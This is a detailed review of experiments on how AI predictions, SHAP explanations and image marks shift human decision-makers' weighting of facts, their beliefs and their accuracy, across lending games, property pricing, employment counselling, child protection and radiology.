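| Patience | Prediction only | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
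| Patience | Prediction and explanation | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Agreeableness | Prediction only | 8.1 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Agreeableness | Prediction and explanation | 8.5 | 0.9 | 7.8 |

When people saw only a prediction, they put less weight on the traits themselves. The weights changed by 63.6% on average and all of them shrank, but the drop was statistically significant only for agreeableness, patience and having older siblings. In the assisted rounds, the regression measures a trait's influence beyond the prediction. Someone who always followed the model would have a weight of zero on every trait, even though the traits still affected their decisions through the prediction. The smaller weights suggest that participants relied on the model for some of the weighing.

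Explanations raised the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 94.6%. Both features had long bars in the explanations. Agreeableness had mattered most to participants at the start, but its bars were short, and explanations cut its weight by 44.7%. Participants who saw explanations also gave the prediction itself 26.8% less weight than the prediction-only group did.

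The percentage for each trait is the effect of the explanation divided by the explanation group's starting weight, not the change in that group's weight. For patience the figure is 94.6%, but the group's weight fell slightly when the bars appeared, from 3.7 to 2.9, while the prediction-only group's weight fell almost to zero. The size of this effect is uncertain. Subtracting the changes in the table gives 1.8 points, but the full regression gives 3.5. In a logit model, a different type of regression, the effect on patience was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The effects on competitiveness and agreeableness were clear in both regressions.

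The researchers declined to interpret four traits: gender, conscientiousness, neuroticism and having younger siblings. At the start, each had a significant weight in one group but not in the other. The differences between the groups were not significant, but they could still distort a comparison of how the weights changed. For example, before any AI help, being male counted against a borrower by 3.9 points in the prediction-only group and by 1.5 in the explanation group. If that gap was due to chance, the two weights would tend to move closer together, and this would look like an effect of the bars. In a 2021 working paper on the same data, Bauer and colleagues had reported that explanations increased the weight on gender, both during the AI help and afterwards. The published paper cautiously left that result out, which leaves it unclear how explanations affected the weight on gender, the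 trait most relevant to discrimination.

### Did participants attend to different facts?

In the working paper, the researchers conclude that explanations moved people's attention from the prediction to the facts that the bars marked as important. This conclusion has some support, because participants went against the model in 27.8% of decisions when they saw explanations and 22.6% when they didn't. Yet both groups thought the model was about equally accurate (70.6% and 71.8%), so the explanations had not made them trust it less.

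The weights also moved in both directions. Agreeableness nearly dropped out of participants' decisions, whereas one would expect every trait to gain weight if the bars had merely prompted people to read the whole list more carefully. Copying the prediction can't explain this either, because the regression controls for the prediction. Participants could have added up the bars to get a finer estimate than the yes-or-no prediction, but this would rarely have led them to overrule it.

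The researchers also measured more directly which traits people wanted to see. Just before and just after the assisted rounds, participants made one investment decision for which they could choose only three of the ten traits to see. In the explanation group, the share who asked for competitiveness rose from 56.5% to 74.1%. The share who asked for patience rose from 20.6% to 28.2%, but compared with the prediction-only group this increase was significant only at the 10% level. Requests for openness fell, but this does not show that people had lost interest in it, because anyone who added competitiveness had to drop another trait.

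The researchers did not track participants' eyes, so the results cover only what participants decided. Ten short facts fit on one screen, and participants may have read all of them in every round. The experiment is good evidence that explanations changed how much weight participants gave to different facts, but weaker evidence about where they looked.

### The most competitive borrowers

The shift did not improve decisions. Participants who saw only predictions made the more profitable choice 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who also saw explanations. The two groups had done about equally well unaided (60.3% and 60.7%).

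The difference came from the most competitive borrowers, who had the longest red bars. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, participants with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants with predictions only. Refusing was usually a mistake, because 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 79.8% of the others. Competitiveness might still matter when the other traits are equal, but participants gave it far too much weight.

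The accuracy figures depend heavily on these repayment rates. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so a participant who invested every time would have done better than the model, and anything that made people warier was bound to lower their scores. The same red bars might have helped participants in a game where most borrowers kept the money. Still, the result shows that people can overreact to one conspicuous feature even when the model has already taken it into account and still predicts repayment.

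### After the bars had gone

When participants judged the original ten borrowers again without help, the explanation group still gave competitiveness 148.6% more weight than it had at the start, and patience 59.4% more. Unlike the earlier percentages, these compare the group with its own starting point. Participants who had seen only predictions returned roughly to their old weights.

The weight participants gave to agreeableness, by contrast, almost disappeared while the bars were on screen but recovered to 7.8 once they were gone, close to the original 8.5. Participants had apparently followed the explanation while they could see it, without changing their minds about agreeable people. Bauer and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and discount information that doesn't. Participants already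 believed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, and the bars matched those beliefs.

One trait is weak evidence for that conclusion, and openness does not fit it neatly. Participants gave openness some weight at the start, but its bars were short, and its weight fell to about zero and stayed there. In the working paper, the researchers suggest that people give up weak beliefs more easily than strong ones, which would explain both cases.

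The new emphasis on competitiveness continued to cost participants money. In the last rounds, those who had seen explanations invested with the most competitive borrowers 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for those who had seen only predictions. Their overall accuracy was also lower, at 56.5% compared with 62.7%.

"Lasting" here means minutes, since the whole session averaged about 27 minutes. The statistical evidence is also less solid than it looks from the percentages. In the published regression, the lasting effect on competitiveness is −4.8 points, significant at the 5% level. In the working paper, which uses slightly different controls and allows for similarity among each person's decisions, the effect is −4.4 points and significant only at the 10% level, while the effect on patience remains significant at 5%.

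The working paper also divides participants by how accurate they thought the model was. Those who guessed it was at least 75% accurate showed a lasting change in the weight they gave competitiveness, while those who guessed lower showed almost none. People may need to trust a model before they learn from its explanations. But participants made these guesses during the assisted rounds, so liking the explanations may have raised their trust instead.

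### Estate agents revise their beliefs

The apartment experiment measured beliefs directly. Its 153 participants worked in the German property industry and had nearly 14 years' experience on average. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments that differed in three features: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green Party voters was below, at or above the city average. The other seven features on the screen were always the same.

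Each professional first used sliders to set how many euros each of the three features added to or took off the price of four apartments. They then priced eight more apartments. Some professionals had no aid, some saw the model's predicted price, and some saw that price with a SHAP value in euros next to each feature. Afterwards, the professionals set the sliders for the first four apartments again, without help.

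On average, professionals who had seen SHAP values moved each slider by €299. The figure was €166 for those with no aid and €165 for those who had seen only the predicted price, so a prediction without an explanation made no difference. To find out whether people had moved towards the explanation, the researchers treated each final belief as a mixture of the old belief and the SHAP value:

final belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × SHAP value

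The more people hold on to their old beliefs, the closer *a* is to 1. Seeing explanations raised the weight on the SHAP values by about 0.25 and lowered the weight on old beliefs by about as much. An agent who thought a high Green vote added €200, and then saw SHAP values averaging €650, would end up about €110 closer to the model.

Confirmation bias appeared here too, at least in part. The researchers counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the agent thought that a balcony raised the price and the explanation also showed a positive effect. The weight on SHAP values was 0.47 for confirming explanations and 0.30 for contradicting ones. The gap was widest for beliefs that the professionals had said they were confident about (0.45 and 0.15), and it was not significant for beliefs they were unsure of.

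The overall result depends on that definition. In the appendix, the researchers tried a stricter one, which also required the SHAP value to be reasonably close to the person's belief. Under it, the overall difference between confirming and contradicting explanations disappeared. The difference remained for confident beliefs but reversed for uncertain ones, which people changed more when the explanation contradicted them. The safer conclusion is that people resist explanations that contradict what they feel sure of.

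This resistance may be reasonable rather than biased. An experienced agent who sees that a balcony supposedly lowers the price has good reason to doubt the model. But confident beliefs can be wrong, and the experiment can't separate stubbornness from sound judgement. Contradiction may also affect the decision itself. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), employment counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation included a feature that conflicted with their beliefs.

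If people mainly accept the explanations they already agree with, the judgments of colleagues who use the same system could diverge, though the experiments did not test this. Bauer and colleagues give the example of recruiters who see explanations showing that the system counts being female against an applicant. Those who already believe that women perform worse would feel vindicated, and the rest would not change their minds. Each recruiter might become more consistent while the group became less so.

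### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

The sliders are an imperfect measure of what the professionals believed. The professionals used them to enter each feature's contribution in euros, which the SHAP values had shown a few minutes earlier, so some may just have repeated numbers they remembered.

The last task avoids this problem. Each professional gave an overall price, without help, for one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The model's training data contained no apartments from Chemnitz. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had been about +€652 per square metre for a high Green vote and −€613 for a low one.

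| Help received earlier | Average estimate, low Green vote | Average estimate, high Green vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Prediction only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Prediction and explanation | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Professionals who had seen explanations gave much lower prices in districts with few Green voters and higher prices in districts with many. They seem to have applied a pattern from Frankfurt and Cologne to Chemnitz, a city the model had never covered. The effect was largest among professionals whose beliefs about Green voters had changed the most, as one would expect if the changed beliefs were responsible.

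Each of the 153 people priced one apartment, and they were spread over three kinds of help and three levels of Green vote, which left only about 17 people in each combination. The effect of a low Green vote was significant at the 5% level, but that of a high vote only at 10%. The effects are also suspiciously large. In the explanation group, the gap between districts with low and high Green votes was almost €3,000, more than twice the gap that the SHAP values had shown for Frankfurt and Cologne. Explanations probably influenced the Chemnitz prices, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The explanation group's estimates were not significantly less accurate than those of the other groups.

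### Learning about borrowers or about the model

A SHAP or LIME value describes how a model reached a prediction. Depending on the model, it may not accurately describe borrowers or apartments, so people who adopt it may be learning a fact or copying an error. The weights people give to features change in both cases, so researchers have to check whether people's unaided judgements improve to tell which happened.

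In the investment experiment, participants got worse, becoming more suspicious of competitive borrowers, who repaid almost as often as anyone else. The professionals' new beliefs about Green voters are harder to judge. The model explained about 72% of the variation in asking prices across seven major German cities, so the association between Green voters and higher prices may well be real in those markets. That still wouldn't show that Green voters raise prices, because a central location may explain both.

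People readily make that kind of mistake. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), participants were given counterfactual explanations, which describe how an AI's prediction would change if a fact were different. They became more likely to see the AI's features as causes in the real world. In the user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of which way an applicant should change it. Participants also assumed that a relationship they had seen for one applicant would hold for others. Bauer's professionals even applied the relationships they had seen to another city.

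Other research casts doubt on two of Bauer and colleagues' broader conclusions. One is that the effects of explanations persist. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations considerably improved how well people classified images while working with an AI, but had no notable benefit for how well they did later. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong, whereas Bauer's investors followed the model less often.

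Predictions alone can pass on what a model has learned. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with recommendations from a biased AI. These participants kept making the AI's errors after the recommendations stopped. Similarly, the novices in the cancer-diagnosis experiment improved after practising with locations and probabilities but no diagnostic features.

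The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), the task in Vicente and Matute's experiments had clear visual criteria, and people could do it well on their own. People can easily pick up a consistent error in such a task from the answers alone. Without the bars, Bauer's investors would have had to work out which of ten traits mattered from 20 yes-or-no predictions, but the bars showed them directly. Explanations may therefore matter most when people could not have worked out the model's pattern themselves, which is also when they are least able to tell whether the pattern is true.

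## Employment counsellors shown the six main risk factors

Wan and colleagues ran a nine-month trial in a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors were assessing real jobseekers. Bauer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, lasted less than an hour and had no consequences for the people or apartments being judged. Every counsellor in the trial saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important to that prediction. The trial therefore tests only what an explanation adds to a prediction. Among jobseekers the model rated as high-risk, the counsellors who saw explanations made less accurate assessments, especially when one of the six features was a college education.

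### One graduate, two screens

When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor has to judge whether their risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) is low, medium or high. The trial's screens were in Portuguese, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a very similar system at Portugal's national employment agency. Counsellors there use the risk level to help decide whether to offer someone retraining, help with a CV or training in how to look for work. The explanations were meant to show counsellors why a person was at risk and suggest what might reduce that risk.

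The researchers trained the model on 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. They randomly assigned three of six job centres to show explanations. At the other three, 77 counsellors saw the model's risk score, a probability, and the corresponding risk level. At the explanation centres, 79 counsellors also saw a panel with the six main risk factors according to SHAP. Both groups saw an older model's assessment as well, because internal rules required it.

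Suppose a 58-year-old college graduate registers after leaving her job by mutual agreement, and the model rates her as high-risk. A counsellor at a control centre sees the word "high" and the probability. A counsellor at an explanation centre also sees a panel of the six facts that raised her risk the most, perhaps including her age, her degree and how she left her job, but nothing that lowered it. For a low-risk jobseeker, the panel would show only facts that lowered the risk, and for a medium-risk one, three of each. Most panels were therefore one-sided in the way that Jethani and colleagues warn about.

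The counsellor then keeps the model's level or replaces it, and rates their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed. The counsellors got no feedback on whether they had been right.

### A belief inferred from overrides

Wan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an explanation contradicts what counsellors believe. They inferred these beliefs from decisions at the control centres rather than asking the counsellors. To do this, they used two LASSO regressions, which drop weakly related features.

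The first regression related the model's predictions to the jobseekers' features. A social integration subsidy, a form of income support, was strongly associated with a high-risk prediction (coefficient 1.16). College education was also associated with a high-risk prediction, but much more weakly (0.13).

The second regression related the same features to whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the model's level. College education had the largest coefficients, which imply that the odds of lowering the level instead of keeping it were about 1.7 times as high for a graduate as for an otherwise similar non-graduate. Wan and colleagues conclude that counsellors thought a college education reduced the risk of long-term unemployment, whereas the model associated it with a higher risk. Wan and colleagues identified no such conflict for any other feature.

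Overrides are an imperfect guide to counsellors' beliefs. A counsellor who lowers a graduate's risk level thinks the risk is smaller than the model predicts, but doesn't necessarily think that a degree reduces it. Counsellors also can't raise a level that is already high, so any feature that the model associates with high risk will tend to be correlated with downward overrides.

The subsidy illustrates both problems. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same trial, lists the subsidy among the features associated with lowering the model's level, but also reports that it was strongly associated with a final assessment of "high". Counsellors apparently agreed that people on the subsidy were at high risk and still lowered some of their levels. The scale probably doesn't fully explain the result for college education, because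 the model's association with it was weak and the counsellors' was strong. But the conflict is less certain than it sounds, and because it describes the counsellors as a group, some of them may have agreed with the model about graduates.

### Accuracy on 5,728 high-risk cases

The main regression covers the 5,728 cases that the model rated as high-risk:

accuracy = γ₀ + γ₁E + γ₂C + γ₃(E × C) + γ₄(risk score) + effects of the calendar quarter

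E is 1 at the explanation centres and 0 at the control centres. C is 1 if college education was among the six SHAP factors. The control centres had no panel, so C is 1 there if college education would have appeared on one. This lets the regression compare similar cases at both kinds of centre. An assessment was accurate if the counsellor kept "high" and the person stayed unemployed for a year, or if the counsellor lowered it and the person did not stay unemployed that long.

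The estimates of γ₁ and γ₃ are −3.5 and −10.4 percentage points. Assessments at the explanation centres were therefore 3.5 points less accurate than at the control centres when college education was not on the panel, and 13.9 points less accurate when it was. The larger gap amounts to about 14 more mistakes for every hundred jobseekers like the 58-year-old graduate.

Two further regressions separate the cases in which counsellors kept "high" from those in which they lowered it. Adding up the coefficients gives these differences between the explanation centres and the control centres:

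| Counsellor's decision | College education among the six factors? | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept "high" | No | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Lowered it | No | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Kept "high" | Yes | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Lowered it | Yes | −19.2 | −0.06 |

When the panel included college education, accuracy was lower whether counsellors followed or overrode the model, but the drop was much larger when they overrode it. Only the extra drop for overrides was statistically significant.

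In ordinary cases at the control centres, where counsellors saw no explanation, lowered assessments were right 43.3 points less often than kept ones. The gap was only 15.6 points in cases where the panel would have listed college education, so the counsellors' doubts about the model's view of graduates seem to have had some basis. At the explanation centres, the gap in those cases was 27.5 points. Seeing the degree listed as a risk factor went with worse decisions in the cases where counsellors had been relatively good at correcting the model.

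Counsellors chose which levels to lower, and the panel may have influenced that choice, so each row of the table may compare different kinds of jobseeker.

The 3.5-point difference could also reflect a slightly better job market near the explanation centres. Keeping a "high" assessment is right only if the person stays unemployed, and lowering it is right only if they don't. If work was easier to find near those centres, kept assessments would be right less often there and lowered ones more often. The first two rows of the table show this pattern, although the differences are small and uncertain. In the last two rows, both kinds of assessment were less accurate at the explanation centres, which a better job market alone would not cause. Counsellors there seem to have been worse at telling which of these graduates would find work.

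Across all jobseekers, any harm must have been small. An earlier paper on the trial, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations had a negligible effect on decision quality and slightly increased confidence. The large drop in accuracy comes from a later analysis of one group of cases, and subgroup results are more likely to be due to chance than a trial's overall result.

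### How one factor might crowd out the rest

Wan and colleagues think the explanations hurt accuracy by misdirecting attention. The counsellor already believes that graduates find work more easily. At a control centre, nothing on the screen connects a graduate's high risk with her degree. The panel makes the connection explicit, so the counsellor notices that the model's assessment conflicts with this belief. The counsellor then concentrates on the degree and thinks less about other relevant facts, such as how long she has been out of work. This leads the counsellor to give the degree too much importance as a cause of what will happen to her, which the researchers call "causal overattribution". Making sense of the conflict also takes mental effort, and both problems make the final assessment worse.

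The account is plausible, because psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to see whatever is most conspicuous as a cause. But the researchers did not measure the counsellors' attention, for example by tracking their eyes or recording how long they spent on the panel.

Estimating decision weights, or how much each fact influenced counsellors' decisions, would have partly tested whether the degree crowds out other facts. If it does, age and time out of work should have less influence when the degree is on the panel. Bauer and colleagues estimated such weights for their investors, but Wan and colleagues analysed only accuracy and confidence.

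Other explanations fit the results about as well. A counsellor who sees a degree listed as a risk factor might decide the model is unreliable and override it on a hunch. Another might give up a sound belief about graduates and keep a "high" rating they would otherwise have lowered. Either reaction would reduce accuracy, even if the counsellor read every fact in the file equally carefully.

It's also unclear whether the difference came from displaying the degree or from these jobseekers being graduates. The regression compares cases where college education was among the six factors with all other high-risk cases, most of which may have involved people without a degree. A comparison with graduates whose degree was not among the six would have been more informative.

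Another limitation was that the panel listed college education with no explanation of why the model associated it with long-term unemployment. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors how the model was trained and what might explain such associations, and showing them afterwards where they or the model went wrong. Sweden's public employment service gives its caseworkers a recommendation with a ranked list of ten factors. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, some caseworkers said they still couldn't work out what had determined a decision.

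### Confidence and familiar factors

Higher confidence did not mean higher accuracy. At the control centres, counsellors who kept "high" were about 0.1 points less confident when college education would have been on the panel, perhaps because they were puzzled that a graduate had such a high score. In these cases, counsellors at the explanation centres were 0.17 points more confident than those at the control centres, although they were right less often. The panel may have made the score less puzzling without improving their judgement. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern among analysts in a high-stakes setting. Several versions of Shapley explanations made them considerably more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate.

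Wan and colleagues emphasise that when counsellors overrode the model, the conflict lowered their confidence. The total difference from the control centres was only −0.06 on a five-point scale. The coefficient for the conflict is larger, at −0.33, but it is measured relative to the other effects in the regression, some of which were positive.

The 2022 analysis looked at the opposite case, in which the panel shows factors that counsellors already consider important. The researchers selected the seven features most closely related to the counsellors' final assessments, including age and whether the person's last contract had simply ended. They counted how many of these seven appeared among the six SHAP factors in each case. Confidence at the explanation centres rose by 0.28 points relative to the control centres when four or more appeared rather than none.

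Most of that 0.28-point difference comes from lower confidence when none of the features on the panel were familiar. In those cases, counsellors at the explanation centres were 0.25 points less confident than those at the control centres. With four or more familiar features, they were only 0.03 points more confident. The difference falls to 0.08 when the comparison group includes cases with one familiar feature, and to 0.03 when it includes cases with two.

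Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, which Bauer and colleagues also found in some of their property professionals. But the counsellors made their final assessments after seeing the model's, so the seven features partly reflect the model's assessments. Five of the seven also appear in the later paper's list of nine features associated with the model's predictions. Some counsellors may have found a factor reassuring because they had seen it on the panel many times, whatever they had believed before the trial.

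### Six centres and a pandemic

The researchers randomised centres, not cases, so the results are less certain than the number of cases makes them look. They say technical limitations prevented them from randomising individual counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the actual choice produced the largest effect of the 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20. A test based on how the researchers assigned the explanations therefore can't give a p-value below 0.05, yet the paper reports the extra 10.4-point drop as significant at the 0.1% level. The 2022 analysis did use a randomisation test, but it reshuffled individual cases as if each had been assigned separately.

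The centres differed greatly in size. One of the three control centres handled 62% of the control group's registrations during the trial, so the comparison depends heavily on what was normal there. The counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but differed in how many jobseekers they saw each month.

Wan and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they estimate the effect of the conflict by comparing cases where college education is among the six factors with cases where it isn't. This cancels out any difference that affects all of a centre's cases equally, but not one that affects only graduates. If the local market for graduates was less predictable near the explanation centres, those centres' assessments would look worse even if nobody read the panel.

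The pandemic makes such differences more likely. The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and whether someone counted as long-term unemployed depended on the following year, so every jobseeker's outcome overlapped with the pandemic. Final assessments in these high-risk cases were about eight points more accurate in the first half of 2020 than in late 2019, probably because more people stayed unemployed as the model had predicted. The regression adjusts for the calendar quarter, but not for any differences in how the pandemic affected graduates around different centres.

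A belief that led to mistakes in 2020 may be sound in a normal year. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the trial and accept that counsellors may know things the model doesn't. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found signs that counsellors in Flanders had valuable private information. An organisation that trained its counsellors to defer whenever an explanation contradicted them could lose that information.

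### A risk score without reasons in child protection

A prediction can also affect what staff discuss even without an explanation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a risk score with child-protection workers in a large county in Colorado. Teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, ranks a child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the service. The workers knew what kinds of information the model used but did not see why a particular child's score was high or low. The experiment therefore compares giving workers only a prediction with giving them no aid.

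The researchers randomised households, so the same workers saw scores for some families and not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Among children whose score was available, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level. An earlier version of the paper by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level.

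The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better whom to investigate within each level of risk. They did not achieve it by following the score, since they investigated no more families than before and no more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't.

Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote as they talked, to find out whether seeing a score had changed the discussions. Software sorted the content into 131 topics, and the researchers tested how well they could predict from those topics whether a team had seen a score. The result was about 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the discussions differed detectably but only slightly. Teams with the score were 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and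 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039).

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them free to consider what had changed. If so, their attention moved towards information the model lacked, the reverse of what Wan and colleagues describe. But the notes are weak evidence for this. The tool scored each child separately, and note-takers usually wrote the scores down, so they may have mentioned siblings just to record whose score was whose. The words about time include "past" and "history", which refer to information the score summarises. The notes also record only part of what team members think about.

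The two trials can't settle whether a score alone is better than a score with reasons, because they differed in too many other ways. The child-protection workers decided in groups, and they always knew about the new allegation, which was important information that the model didn't use. Their training had also prepared them to overrule the score. One example was a child with no history of contact with the service, who would probably get a low score even though the law requires the team to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Knowing what the model had left out may have helped these workers at least as much as the absence of an explanation.

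## Marked medical images and doctors' eye movements

Radiologists worked with highlighting long before SHAP existed. In computer-aided detection, software marks suspicious places on a scan, and the radiologist decides whether each one shows disease. The marks might help because people often overlook rare things. *The message matters*, a paper on how such systems affect cancer detection, cites one estimate that radiologists miss 20–40% of breast cancers at initial screening.

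A mark on a scan is the software's prediction about one place in the image, not a feature attribution. A circle around a shadow, for example, means that the shadow may be cancer. Studies of these marks therefore don't test explanations without predictions, but they can directly test whether highlighting draws attention away from the rest of the image. Researchers know where the disease is, so they can count how often readers miss unmarked tumours. If marks only helped readers notice more, they would find unmarked tumours as often as they do without any help.

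### When the marks get worse

Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read digitised mammograms from 120 cases, 85 of which contained an abnormality. They read the images in five versions, one without marks and four in which software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

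The most accurate marks significantly improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks became less accurate, performance fell, and the radiologists missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas. All seven radiologists showed the same trends.

Radiologists have good reason to search unmarked areas less closely when the software is reliable. If it marks 90 of every 100 abnormalities, only ten are left to find, but if it marks 50, there are 50 left. Radiologists should therefore have searched the unmarked areas harder as the marks became less accurate, yet they missed more abnormalities there. Perhaps they didn't realise how much the software was leaving out, or perhaps the extra false marks took up their time. Detection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show where the radiologists looked.

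### A smaller share of the breast

Eye-tracking can show where people looked. The eye moves in jumps and takes in detail mainly during the pauses between them, called fixations. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a camera in front of the screen recorded the reflections of two infrared lights in each radiologist's eyes, which showed exactly where on the screen they were looking.

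The radiologists read the images with and without a commercial AI system. The system marked calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*. It also gave each region a suspicion score of up to 100, so the readers had a prediction as well as a mark.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
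| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

Only the first two of the four differences were statistically significant. Attention literally moved from the rest of the breast to the suspicious area. The marks kept doctors' eyes on the lesion longer but apparently didn't bring them there any sooner.

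Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, also rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the radiologists searched more efficiently, and on average that seems right. But the average over 75 cancers can improve even if radiologists do worse on a few of them. If the AI marks almost every cancer, a reader who neglects the rest of the breast loses very little accuracy overall, but all of that loss is among the few women whose cancer has no mark.

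Marks can lead doctors to search more of an image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a nodule or mass. The radiologists believed that an AI had placed the boxes on the images, but the researchers had arranged for 80% of the lesions to have a correct box. When a box was correct, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also took 4.9 seconds longer in total and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. An older study of colon CT scans, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), also found that with marks, readers looked at polyps sooner but took longer overall.

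Practice may partly explain the wider search in the chest X-ray study. All three radiologists saw the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, when they knew the task and may have worked faster. The comparison also covers only images with a correct box, so it doesn't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched when the box was missing.

The three radiologists' accuracy differed sharply on the twelve X-rays that had a lesion but no box. One got eight right without the AI display and two with it. The other two did slightly better with it, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist whose accuracy fell was also the fastest of the three and covered the least of the lungs, with or without boxes. With three readers and twelve images this could be a coincidence, but an average would have hidden that one radiologist found few of the unmarked lesions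 when using the display.

Experience may account for some of the variation. *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, by Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, compared six trainee radiologists with six experts, who read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after using an AI that added marks and confidence scores. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 squares, recorded the order in which each person looked at them, and counted how many changes it would take to turn one sequence into another. For example, A-B-C-D and A-C-D differ by one change out of four, which gives a score of 0.25. Someone who searches every image in the same order will have low scores.

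The trainees' sequences became much less alike when they had the AI and stayed that way after it was removed. The experts' sequences hardly changed. Some loss of regularity is inevitable when marks appear in a different place on each image, and an irregular search isn't necessarily a bad one. The lasting change is more worrying because the trainees no longer had marks to follow, although tiredness or boredom could also have caused it.

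### Cancers without a mark

The most direct recent evidence on unmarked findings comes from *Automation bias in action*, a July 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the main results. The study tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first assessed the mammograms unaided, then six weeks later used a commercial AI that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it falsely marked.

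On the 14 unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, so the typical reader went from finding ten of them to finding five or six. This is a very large effect for such experienced readers, and it is what one would expect if marks draw attention away from unmarked areas.

The eye movements changed far less. On these cases, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that readers missed lesions because they searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. Reduced searching may explain some of the misses, but a radiologist can also look straight at a tumour and decide that it is harmless. A reader who trusts the AI may decide this partly because the AI did not mark the tumour.

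The results for healthy women suggest the same thing. When the AI produced false marks, readers were right more often than when unaided (specificity was 39% versus 21%). Since they recalled fewer healthy women and also found fewer unmarked cancers, they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone unless the AI's scores were high. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a suspicious region when unaided, but only two did with the AI, which had scored its three marks at 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. A greater reluctance to recall would resemble the change in criterion that Benk and Miller measured, although they found a shift towards saying yes.

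Fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56), but reports of the study disagree about which cases account for this. AuntMinnie attributes it to cases with unmarked cancers, and Hall to cases with false marks. Hall's version is probably correct, because Hall quotes Taib describing a quicker and more superficial review of false marks. Taib also said that correct suggestions did not change how people looked at the images. This makes it less likely that the readers had simply grown careless by the second round, because carelessness would have affected every kind of case.

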